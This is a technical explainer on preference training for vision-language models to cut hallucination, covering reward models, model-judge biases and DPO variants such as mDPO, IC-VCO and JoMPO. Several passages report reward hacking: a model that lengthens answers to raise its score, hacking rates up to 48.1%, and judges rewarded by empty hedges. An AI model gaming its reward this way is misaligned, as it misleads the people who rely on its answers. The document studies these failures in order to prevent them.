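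P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

In the earlier kitchen example, if the sentence about the vase has a score of 2 and the one about the forks has a score of 1, the vase sentence has a 73% chance of winning. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result.

A reward model learns to produce such scores. Developers usually copy the instruction-tuned vision-language model and replace its output layer with one that gives a single number. This network takes in the image, the question and an answer. Training adjusts it to lower

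loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected),

averaged over all pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the raters chose the vase and 1.31 if they chose the forks, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then stands in for the raters and scores the vision-language model's answers. The quantity to maximise is

reward − β × drift,

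where drift measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, and β sets the cost of moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike any that the raters compared, where the scores mean little.

The difference between two scores reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer, not how serious the other answer's error is. Suppose raters choose an accurate answer over one with a false detail only 70% of the time, because the detail is easy to overlook. The best-fitting score difference is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Suppose they also choose the smoother of two equally accurate answers 90% of the time, which gives log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If the two effects add up, a smooth answer with the false detail scores 1.35 higher than a plain answer without it. The formula predicts that the smooth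 answer would win 79% of the time, so reinforcement learning would favour it despite the false detail.

### LLaVA-RLHF

These numbers are invented, but the first vision-language model trained this way had a similar problem with length. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 comparisons for about $3,000. Crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and considered helpfulness only if the two answers tied. However, a single reward model learned from both kinds of choice, so its score mixed accuracy with helpfulness.

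In early trials, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. It had started as a copy of an instruction-tuned model that made such errors itself. The vision-language model learned to get higher scores by writing longer answers, without making them more accurate.

Sun and colleagues responded by giving the reward model facts to check answers against. These were five human-written captions for each MSCOCO photograph, and written explanations of the correct answers for one set of multiple-choice questions. The reward model had these facts during both training and scoring. If an answer mentioned forks and none of the captions did, the missing mention was some evidence that the forks were invented. The researchers also subtracted points for length and for wrong answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

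The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates the general quality of answers. MMHal-Bench scores run from 0 to 6, and higher is better.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF with facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

Ordinary RLHF raised the general quality score by seven points but didn't reduce hallucination. Adding the facts and penalties together improved the MMHal-Bench score slightly, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the captions. Captions also leave things out, so the reward model may penalise an answer for correctly mentioning the pendant lights above a table if no caption mentions them.

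One of the paper's examples of a more helpful answer is doubtful. When asked where a photograph was taken, the instruction-tuned model answered "the Houston airport". After RLHF, the model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport. Houston has two large airports, and the reference answer, which relies on a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" slogan, doesn't specify which one.

Later methods supply more facts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes ContextRL, which gives the reward model a full reference solution, and RuCL, which uses graded checklists. Reward hacking remains common. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports hacking rates of up to 48.1% when the reward depended only on the outcome. The rate was even higher among responses whose reward had risen during training, so training was creating new failures. Larger models hacked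 the reward less often, but size alone did not solve the problem.

### How far people agree

Researchers usually measure judges against people, who often disagree with each other. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) had three professional annotators compare each pair of outputs in three tasks that involved generating or editing images. The researchers then dropped about half of the pairs because the annotators tied, disagreed widely or had no clear preference. On the remaining pairs, the annotators agreed 95.6% of the time. The paper's figure of over 90% for human accuracy therefore describes the clearer cases.

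Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, rechecked pairs from existing preference datasets, including some that people had labelled. They started with 3,785 pairs on which four small models had all disagreed with the label, and kept 932. They rejected the rest because the label was wrong, both answers were wrong, the answers differed only in style, or the image or question was unsuitable. Pairs on which models disagree with the label are more likely to be mislabelled, so this rejection rate can't be applied to the full datasets. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators' average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.70, which corresponds to agreement on 85% of pairs if each answer wins about half the time.

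Raters can agree on the less accurate answer if they miss the same error. If each of three raters independently has a 60% chance of missing a small false detail, at least two will miss it about 65% of the time, and the answer that reads better may then win. Neither study measured how often people miss visual errors. Asking people to correct answers, as *RLHF-V* did, at least makes them look for such errors.

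### How often model judges are right

Model judges are cheaper than people but make more mistakes. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 examples, and the best judges matched the experts' choice on 72% of them. The table shows results from the harder second version. The table's middle column covers reasoning about images, the only one of the four tasks that doesn't involve generating or editing them. A judge that guessed would score 50%.

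| Judge | Reasoning about images (%) | Average of four tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.0 | 59.0 |

A judge's accuracy on one task is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did no better than guessing on the reasoning pairs, yet it was the judge in ViPSy, one of the most successful methods in the previous section. In ViPSy it mostly had to list the objects that two pictures shared, which is much easier.

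GPT-4o was right on 65.4% of the pairs in VL-RewardBench, and Qwen2-VL-72B on only 39.5%. Scores can fall below chance because most of the pairs were ones that smaller models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, had got wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at perception, with error rates above 67% on whether objects are present and what they are, compared with 41.8% on reasoning. But the researchers had not filtered the reasoning pairs in the same way, which probably explains part of the gap.

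Many of the judges' errors seem to be systematic, which leaves room for reward hacking. When Hu and colleagues had judges decide each case nine times and took the majority, accuracy rose by about one point for the GPT and Gemini models and not at all for Qwen3-VL. Judges also favoured reasoning that included pictures. When only one of two responses included pictures, GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time if they had preferred that response and 38.9% of the time if they had preferred the text-only one.

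An imperfect judge can still be useful. When GPT-5 picked the best of eight answers by GPT-4o on EMMA, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose from 32% to 45%. But a high benchmark rank doesn't guarantee that a reward model will reduce hallucination. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained small scoring layers on the internal vectors of a frozen model, using automatically altered examples instead of human labels. Two versions trained on different halves of those examples tied on the reward benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucination. Retraining the scoring layer on the model's own answers, labelled by an automatic checker, cut caption hallucination by 5.1 points on the CHAIR metric but lowered the layer's scores on every reward benchmark.

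### Judging without the image

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested whether judges use the image at all. They had 26 models rate answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black or unrelated one and had them rate the same answers again. The questions required the image, so the ratings should have fallen sharply. The table gives the average fall as a share of the largest possible fall. For example, a drop from 9 to 7 is two points out of a possible eight, or 25%.

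| Judge | Black image (%) | Unrelated image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68 | 96 |
| o3 | 28 | 34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8 | 21 |
| Average of all judges | 29 | 52 |

The judges lowered their ratings by 98% of the possible amount on average when given an unrelated question, so they had little trouble noticing a mismatch in the text. But LLaVA-Critic-72B lowered its ratings by only 15% when given a black image, even though it was trained specifically as a judge.

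Lee and colleagues also found that judges tended to favour their own answers and longer versions of the same answer. Instructing judges to examine the question, the image and the answer in turn raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall reliability score from 0.66 to 0.73 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.61 to 0.65.

### Hedges and stock phrases

Style can affect a judge's score even when the judge has the facts. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to change only the style of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions. For example, they replaced "there is" with "there appears to be". They also opened most answers with "Based on the visual information in the image" and added a stock closing sentence that made no checkable claim. The claims about the image stayed the same but were now hedged.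 Three judges then scored both versions.

| Judge | Score, original → restyled | Flagged as hallucinated, original → restyled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 2.38 → 2.58 | 56.3 → 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 → 2.35 | 62.5 → 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 → 2.29 | 63.5 → 60.4 |

All three scores rose by a statistically significant 0.17 to 0.20, but the number of flagged answers fell by only one to three. Some of the increase may be reasonable, since more than half of the original answers contained a hallucination and a false claim does less harm when it is hedged. The opening and closing phrases deserve no credit, but the test added them together with the hedges, so it can't separate their effects. MMHal-Bench's standard prompt already includes a list of what the image contains and a human-written reference answer, so giving a judge facts to check against, as LLaVA-RLHF did, evidently does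 not remove its preference for a certain style.

The same preference appears in training data. In VLFeedback, where GPT-4V rated the answers, Liang and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers of similar length. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges (2,664 versus 1,794). This could partly reflect better models hedging more often. But when the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on pairs labelled by these ratings, its answers on three benchmarks contained 2.3 times as many hedges as before. That figure is not adjusted for any change in answer length.

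After training, 98% of the model's AMBER descriptions contained a hedge, up from 79%. Hedges are useful when they mark the claims a model is unsure of, but a reader learns little from them if they appear in nearly every answer. The labels also carried some information about the images, since the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 35.6% to 32.7%.

### A grounding score from shared features

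Liang and colleagues propose labeling pairs without a judge, by comparing the model's internal vectors for the image with those for the answer. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a long list of features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as zebras.

Their version, MA-SAE, divides the list in three. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, only image vectors can activate the first 6,144 features, only text vectors can activate the next 6,144, and both can activate the remaining 8,192. Training encourages an image and its accompanying text to activate the same shared features. Phrases like "seems to" tend to activate text-only features, which the score ignores:

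grounding score = shared features active for both image and answer / shared features active for the answer.

Suppose the kitchen photograph activates shared features for table, chair, vase, flower and window. The sentence about the vase activates table, chair, vase and flower, so it scores 4/4. The sentence about the forks activates table, fork and knife, so it scores 1/3 and loses. Real answers activate many more features, and few of those features match an object so neatly.

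The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same candidate answers with different labels, then repeated the comparison with answers that the model wrote itself.

| Candidate answers | Labels | AMBER descriptions with an invented object (%) | AMBER coverage (%) | Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 35.6 | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| Other models' | Model judge | 32.7 | 54.3 | 43.7 |
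| Other models' | Grounding score | 17.2 | 48.0 | 18.7 |
| Its own | Model judge | 28.7 | 50.8 | 42.3 |
| Its own | Grounding score | 23.8 | 51.0 | 23.0 |

The grounding score favoured the shorter answer in 76% of pairs drawn from other models' answers and 59% of pairs drawn from the model's own. After training on other models' answers, the model mentioned fewer real objects. Coverage held up when it trained on its own answers, but the lead on AMBER shrank from 15.5 points to 4.9. Shorter answers probably explain some of the larger lead, but not all of it. On 442 images where both models trained on other models' answers named exactly the same real objects, the grounding-score version invented an object in 15.8% of descriptions, compared with 31.7% for the judge version.

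In a separate test, Liang and colleagues changed one object in each of more than 2,000 accurate captions to a plausible one that was not in the image, such as a fork to a knife. The grounding score preferred the accurate caption 88.4% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the model judge. The two captions in each pair had the same style and nearly the same length, so neither style nor length could explain the preference.

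The score probably misjudges several kinds of answer. "There is a table" would get full marks in our example despite leaving out almost everything. The score counts each feature only once, so an answer that gives the wrong number of chairs may not lose any points. The correct statement "there are no forks" could lose points for activating the fork feature. If the model's image vectors already contain a trace of forks because forks often appear on tables, the score may count invented forks as supported. Liang and colleagues suggest that the score might distinguish "a man feeding a horse" from "a horse feeding a man", because the vectors reflect context, but they did not test this.

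### Checking the labels and repairing the answers

A team can also keep its model judges and use them to inspect existing pairs. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, did this with 8,386 pairs from an earlier project, HSA-DPO:

1. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini each check whether the chosen answer is clearly better supported by the image, keeps the important correct details and adds no important hallucination.
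2. If either judge approves, the pair stays.
3. If both reject it, LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrites the chosen answer, using the judges' reasons. The rejected answer stays the same.
4. GPT-4.1-mini checks the rewritten answer. The pair returns to the dataset only if it passes.

The judges initially rejected 568 pairs, of which 244 were restored after repair. When the researchers added two short worked text examples to the prompt, rejections more than doubled to 1,254, of which 746 were restored. No person checked which set of decisions was better.

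The rule in step 2 is lenient. If each judge independently approved 20% of bad pairs, 36% would get through, compared with 4% if both had to approve. But requiring both approvals would discard more good pairs. If each judge wrongly rejected 10% of those, the loss would rise from 1% to 19%.

Checking the pairs made little difference to the trained model. Ordinary DPO on the unchecked pairs cut the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object from 53.0% to 37.7%. Training on the checked pairs cut it to 36.0%, or about five fewer descriptions out of 300. With the two examples in the prompt, the share was 40.3%. On AMBER, the unchecked pairs did slightly better than either checked set. Alqahtani and colleagues also changed the training formula for the checked pairs, so the results don't isolate the effect of checking.

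### Testing a judge before using it

A few hundred answers from the model the team plans to train are enough for a first test of a judge. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

- Have two people label the pairs independently while looking for errors in the image, and settle their disagreements. Compare the judge's choices with theirs separately for objects, colours, counts and positions.
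- Present every pair in both orders. If the winner changes with the order, drop the pair or treat it as a tie.
- Replace the image with a black one, then with an unrelated one. Scores for answers that need the image should fall sharply.
- Change one detail in an accurate answer to something plausible but false, and keep the rest. The judge should choose the accurate version nearly every time.
- Add hedges, a stock opening and a longer restatement, one at a time. Empty phrases should not raise the score, and the team should decide in advance how much credit a justified hedge deserves.
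- Count how often the judge chooses the longer answer when people think the two are equally good.
- Reword the judge's prompt and see how many verdicts change.
- If the judge also wrote some of the answers, check whether it favours them more than people do.
- Repeat the tests on the trained model's answers, because training may have found weaknesses in the judge that the original answers did not expose.

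## Training on the pairs so that the image counts

LLaVA-RLHF trained a separate reward model on its pairs, but most later teams skip that step and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues designed DPO for text-only models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). When the pairs include images, a model can lower its training loss by learning which wording tends to be preferred, regardless of what the image shows.

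### From a reward to a loss

DPO has the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise

average reward − β × drift.

Let x be the input (the image and the question) and y an answer with reward r(x, y). The model in training gives the answer a probability p(y | x), and the frozen reference model gives it q(y | x). Drift is the average of log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] over the answers that the model writes, and β sets the cost of each unit of drift. The derivation has four steps:

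1. For any given reward, the best model has an exact formula: p(y | x) = q(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). It takes the reference model's probabilities and scales up the answers with high rewards. Z(x) is the sum of q(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Nobody can compute Z(x), because there are far too many possible answers. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + β log Z(x).
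3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same input, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels.
4. The remaining formula contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Training adjusts p to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means lowering

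loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of the chosen answer − β × log-ratio of the rejected answer).

An answer's log-ratio is log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)], and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

The loss penalizes drift only implicitly, through its use of the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. This is exactly equivalent to an explicit penalty only for the ideal solution in step 1. In practice, the loss depends only on answers in the dataset, so nothing directly stops the model from drifting on other answers.

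### One update

Before training, p and q are the same, so every log-ratio is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the kitchen sentence about the vase, the chosen one, has a log-ratio of +2, and the sentence about the forks has −3. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen sentence and a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so an average rise of 17% per word is enough for the 13-word vase sentence. With β = 0.1,

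margin = 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5

loss = −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47.

The next update again makes the chosen sentence more likely and the rejected one less likely. Its strength is proportional to σ(−margin), which has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.38. Updates are therefore largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly and small for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

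The margin depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −5 and −10 would also give a margin of 0.5, even though the model would have become less likely to write either sentence. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that the probability of chosen answers often fell in this way when they trained vision-language models.

### The same loss without the picture

The model can lower the loss without using the image, even though the input x includes it. A preference dataset usually shows each pair of answers with only one image, never with a second image that would reverse the label. If the model learns to make "forks and knives" less likely at every dining table, the loss is the same 0.47 as if it had checked this particular table. The model will then tend to leave out forks when it describes a kitchen that has them.

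Wang and colleagues tested for this by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, then again with every image removed. Ordinary DPO raised the model's MMHal-Bench score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6. The version trained without images did about as well or slightly better.

So the images contributed nothing measurable to the training. But even ordinary DPO produced only a tiny gain on a test of 96 questions, which means that the model learned little from any of the pairs. Silkie's pairs also made a shortcut easy, because they compared answers from different models with different styles.

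### A second image and an anchor

Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The image term keeps the chosen answer fixed and changes the picture:

loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio with the true image − β × log-ratio with a cropped image).

Suppose the vase sentence has a log-ratio of +2 with the true photograph and +1.8 with the cropped one. Training has made the sentence more likely by almost the same amount with either picture. The margin is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the image loss is 0.68, just below its starting value of 0.69. The ordinary DPO loss for this pair has fallen to 0.47, but the image term still has nearly its full effect on training. The image loss falls only if the sentence's log-ratio with the true photograph rises relative to its log-ratio with the cropped one.

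The anchor stops the chosen answer from becoming less likely:

loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of the chosen answer − δ),

with δ set to 0. At a log-ratio of +2 this is 0.60, and at −5 it is 0.97, so the model can no longer improve the margin for free by making both answers less likely.

The table compares ordinary DPO and mDPO on the same 10,000 pairs. The two hallucination columns give the share of descriptions with at least one invented object.

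| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, before | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B, ordinary DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

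The LLaVA results are more convincing than the Bunny results. After mDPO, Bunny's responses included noticeably fewer real objects, which explains some of its improvement. LLaVA's responses included about as many real objects as before training and far fewer invented ones.

Most of the benefit comes from the image term. On Object HalBench, adding only the anchor to ordinary DPO lowered Bunny's hallucination rate from 44.3% to 40.3%, while adding only the image term lowered it to 34.3%. On MMHal-Bench, about half of Bunny's gain over ordinary DPO came from questions with a false premise about the image, where its score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. This is consistent with a model that uses the image, though there are only about a dozen such questions.

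### Which picture to reject

The rejected image should be wrong for the answer but hard to tell from the right one. Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.7% when Wang and colleagues used a random photograph as the rejected image, compared with 27.0% when they used the crop. A photograph of a street, for example, makes the task too easy because the model can reject it without looking for the vase.

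Crops have problems too. The paper describes the best setting as "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean keeping that much or removing it. Later papers seem to use the second meaning. Either way, a random crop sometimes leaves the vase in view, and the image term then lowers the probability the model gives to a true sentence. A model might also learn to detect crops without learning anything about vases.

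*RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the crop with a similar photograph retrieved from the training set. GPT-4o mini blanks out details in a good answer, and a vision-language model fills the blanks from the retrieved photograph. If that photograph shows another kitchen, "a vase of flowers" might become "a bowl of fruit". The completed text is used as the rejected answer, and the retrieved photograph is used as the rejected image.

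The image term added little on these pairs. On POPE's questions about absent objects chosen at random, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 88.2 with ordinary DPO and 88.7 with the image term. Both versions scored 85.2 on POPE's hardest questions. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B gained more, rising from 88.9 to 90.6 on the random questions and from 86.5 to 87.0 on the hardest.

### Two pictures in one prompt

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, object to image terms of this kind on mathematical grounds. Z(x) cancels in step 3 of the derivation because both answers respond to the same input. Changing the image changes the input, so the difference between the two values of β log Z(x) remains. Nobody can compute this difference, so methods like mDPO leave it out, which gives each example an unknown offset.

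Their method, in-context visual contrastive optimisation (IC-VCO), puts both pictures into one prompt, for example the kitchen photograph and a copy in which an image editor has replaced the vase with a bowl of fruit. The prompt ends with "respond based on the first image" or "respond based on the second image". The vase sentence is preferred when the prompt refers to the original, and the fruit-bowl sentence when it refers to the copy. In each case, both sentences respond to the same prompt and pictures, so Z(x) cancels again.

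Reversing the label also prevents a model from lowering its average loss by using the text alone. Suppose a model prefers the vase sentence by a margin of 0.5 whichever picture the prompt names. Its loss is 0.47 when the vase is right and 0.97 when the fruit bowl is right. The average is 0.72, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get with no preference.

Users normally supply one image, so IC-VCO also trains on single images with ordinary DPO and an anchor. When the two-image prompt gives a correct preference with more confidence than the single image does, another term pulls the single-image preference towards the two-image one.

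A vision-language model plans one small change to each picture, Qwen-Image-Edit makes the change, and the vision-language model checks the result and corrects the new answer. This produced 19,453 usable examples from about 21,400 originals. At 14 seconds per edit, one processor would need a little over three days.

The table gives averages over five benchmarks. "Generated" means an image generator drew the whole second picture from a description, which usually changes the style and background too.

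| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary DPO, generated pictures | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| Ordinary DPO, edited pictures | 60.4 | 66.1 |
| mDPO, edited pictures | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| IC-VCO, generated pictures | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| IC-VCO, edited pictures | 63.4 | 66.8 |

On the edited pictures, ordinary DPO raised LLaVA-OneVision's score by 3.6 points, and IC-VCO scored only 0.7 points higher than DPO. Part of DPO's gain comes from fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which Deng and colleagues did before applying each method. But DPO also trained on both pictures of each pair, so the data alone probably discouraged the text shortcut. A team with such pairs may get most of the benefit without a new loss function.

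The evidence on whether the leftover offset does harm is mixed. When Deng and colleagues regrouped the same material so that training compared pictures instead of answers, the average fell by 0.6 points with edited pictures and 2.0 with generated ones. But mDPO has the same offset and still beat ordinary DPO in all four of their comparisons. mDPO's anchor may be part of the reason, since removing the anchors from IC-VCO lowered the score by 2.2 points, more than removing any other part did.

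IC-VCO also made LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave worse at judging relations between objects, lowering its AMBER score for relations from 74.5 to 70.5. Only 4% of the edits changed a relation, which suggests that models improve mainly on the kinds of detail that differ between the pictures.

### Ranking the right picture, no picture and the wrong picture

In *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, Kim and Yoon (2026) searched about 17 million existing pictures for contrasting pairs that CLIP represents as nearly identical (similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, represents as different (below 0.6). Two photographs of a butterfly facing opposite ways would be an example. Vision-language models tend to miss such differences because most image encoders are based on CLIP. GPT-4o then wrote a question and two contrasting answers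 for each of the 5,025 pairs.

The method, JoMPO, ranks three inputs for the same answer by log-ratio, which should be highest with the matching picture, lower with no picture, and lowest with the contrasting picture. The loss is the negative log of the probability of drawing that order, first picking the matching picture from all three inputs and then "no picture" from the remaining two. At the start every order is equally likely, so the probability is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and the loss is 1.79. JoMPO applies this ranking to both answers and adds ordinary DPO for both pictures.

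The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with every trained version using the same 5,025 pairs.

| Training | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 28.3 | 26.8 | 59.0 |
| DPO with a cropped-image term | 26.0 | 23.0 | 57.6 |
| JoMPO | 12.3 | 20.8 | 58.9 |

Unusually, coverage rose while hallucination fell, so the model was not just describing less of each picture. Some of the rise may come from two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning before JoMPO. The ranking accounts for much of the rest of the improvement, since the AMBER rate was 24.0% without it and 20.8% with it.

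The "no picture" level makes a correct answer less likely when the image is missing, but it doesn't train the model to report that the image is missing, so the model could still give a different answer with full confidence.

In a separate comparison, Kim and Yoon found that the choice of rejected image mattered less than it had for mDPO. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 81.7% with the contrasting pictures, 81.4% with crops and 80.9% with random pictures.

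### Pairs from a better and a worse view

P²-DPO, short for perceptual processing DPO, varies the picture while the model is writing the pairs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, start from cases in which a model's attention is on the right region but its answer is wrong. They make two kinds of pair without human labels:

- For a focus pair, the model writes the chosen answer with an enlarged crop of the region it attended to, and the rejected answer with that region partly erased.
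- For a robustness pair, the model writes the rejected answer from a noisy copy of the image. It writes the chosen answer from the clean image, with a decoding method that favours words the clean image makes more likely than the noisy one does.

The model trains on the focus pairs with the original image, so it has to learn to answer without the crop. It trains on the robustness pairs with the noisy copy. Another loss term makes the chosen focus answer more likely with the crop than with the erased image. The focus pairs get more weight when CLIP scores the crop as a better match for the question than the whole image.

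The method assumes that a better view of the image gives a better answer, and nobody checks which answer is right. Like RLAIF-V, it can't correct an error that appears in both answers.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, P²-DPO lowered the share of AMBER descriptions with an invented object from 36.4% to 26.7%. Ordinary DPO on the human-corrected RLHF-V pairs lowered it only to 34.5%. Zhang and colleagues also looked at questions about text in images where the model's attention was already concentrated on the answer. P²-DPO raised accuracy on these questions from 66.3% to 70.1%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 65.7%. This supports their claim that the method helps a model use what it attends to.

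However, the paper's separate test of the method's parts gives the full method a rate of 29.3% on AMBER instead of 26.7%. The other scores in the two tables are almost identical. The paper does not explain the gap, which is larger than many of the improvements reported in this field.

### A caption as the contrast

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, ask whether a model uses extra context, by which they mean an accurate description of the image in the prompt. They call their measure contextual preference gain:

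gain = DPO margin with the description − DPO margin without it.

If the margin for the vase sentence is 0.50 with a description that mentions the vase and 0.48 without the description, the gain is 0.02. Gains for ordinary DPO and two of its variants clustered near zero, and models with higher gains hallucinated less. C²-DPO adds a term that rewards a larger gain. It also applies ordinary DPO without the description, because the model could otherwise increase the gain by getting worse when the description is missing.

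They trained on the SENTINEL pairs, which already come with error-free descriptions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 5.9% with ordinary DPO on these pairs and 4.8% with C²-DPO. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the rate fell from 2.5% to 1.6%, which the paper reports as a 36% reduction, though on 300 descriptions the difference is about three descriptions. Both models improved by a little over one point on AMBER.

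Even a large gain would show only that the model uses the description. Both halves of the comparison include the image, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the model relies on it. A model could score well by getting better at copying from accurate text while still ignoring the image.

### Weighting parts of the answer

Some methods also change how the loss treats the text. *CHiP* (2025) combines preferences at three levels (the whole response, the segment and the single token) with an image term like mDPO's. In the kitchen example, the response level compares the full descriptions, while the finer levels give more weight to "forks and knives".

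Deciding which words to weight most is a difficulty in token-level training. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that earlier methods gave most weight to words that already depend on the image, which the model has already learned. Their method, UE-DPO, finds the word the model would write from a blurred image, then compares the scores of that word and the correct word on the clear image. If the word from the blurred image, such as "forks", still outscores the correct word, "vase", the model is probably guessing from language. UE-DPO then gives "vase" more weight in the chosen answer. It also reduces the penalty on some image-dependent words in the rejected answer, so that training is less likely to suppress true details there.

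### Choosing the settings

The published settings for LLaVA models vary widely.

| Method | β | Learning rate (millionths) | Passes through the data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 10,000 |
| IC-VCO | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 19,453 |
| C²-DPO | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 8,600 |
| JoMPO | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 | 5,025 |

A lower β lets the model move further from the reference model. To reach a margin of 0.5, the log-ratios must differ by 5 when β is 0.1 and by 10 when β is 0.05. The learning rate and the number of passes also affect how far the model moves, so a β copied from another paper may not have the same effect. Within one setup, the value of β seems to matter only moderately. Kim and Yoon varied β from 0.05 to 0.5, and after two passes JoMPO's AMBER rate stayed between 20.8% and 23.8%. The lowest β gave the lowest rate but also the lowest coverage.

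Most of these teams freeze the original weights and train small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. Switching these matrices off restores the reference model, so the teams don't need a second full copy in memory. Kim and Yoon added such matrices to the image encoder and the connector as well as the language model during their initial fine-tuning. If the encoder stays frozen, preference training can teach the model to use its image vectors better but cannot add detail the vectors lack. Neither Kim and Yoon nor Wang and colleagues tested how much difference it makes to train the encoder rather than freeze it.

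Training sets typically contain a few thousand to twenty thousand examples. More data helped mDPO and JoMPO within that range, but Wang and colleagues found no such trend for ordinary DPO on their pairs. Extra pairs that only repeat the same clues in the wording do nothing more to train the model to use the image. A team whose results have levelled off should therefore try pairs with better contrasts before collecting more of the same kind.

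### Signs of overtraining

The training loss keeps falling during overtraining, so a team needs a few hundred held-out pairs. The clearest sign of overtraining is a margin that keeps growing on the training pairs but stalls or shrinks on the held-out pairs. A negative log-ratio for the chosen answers means the model is becoming less likely to write good answers.

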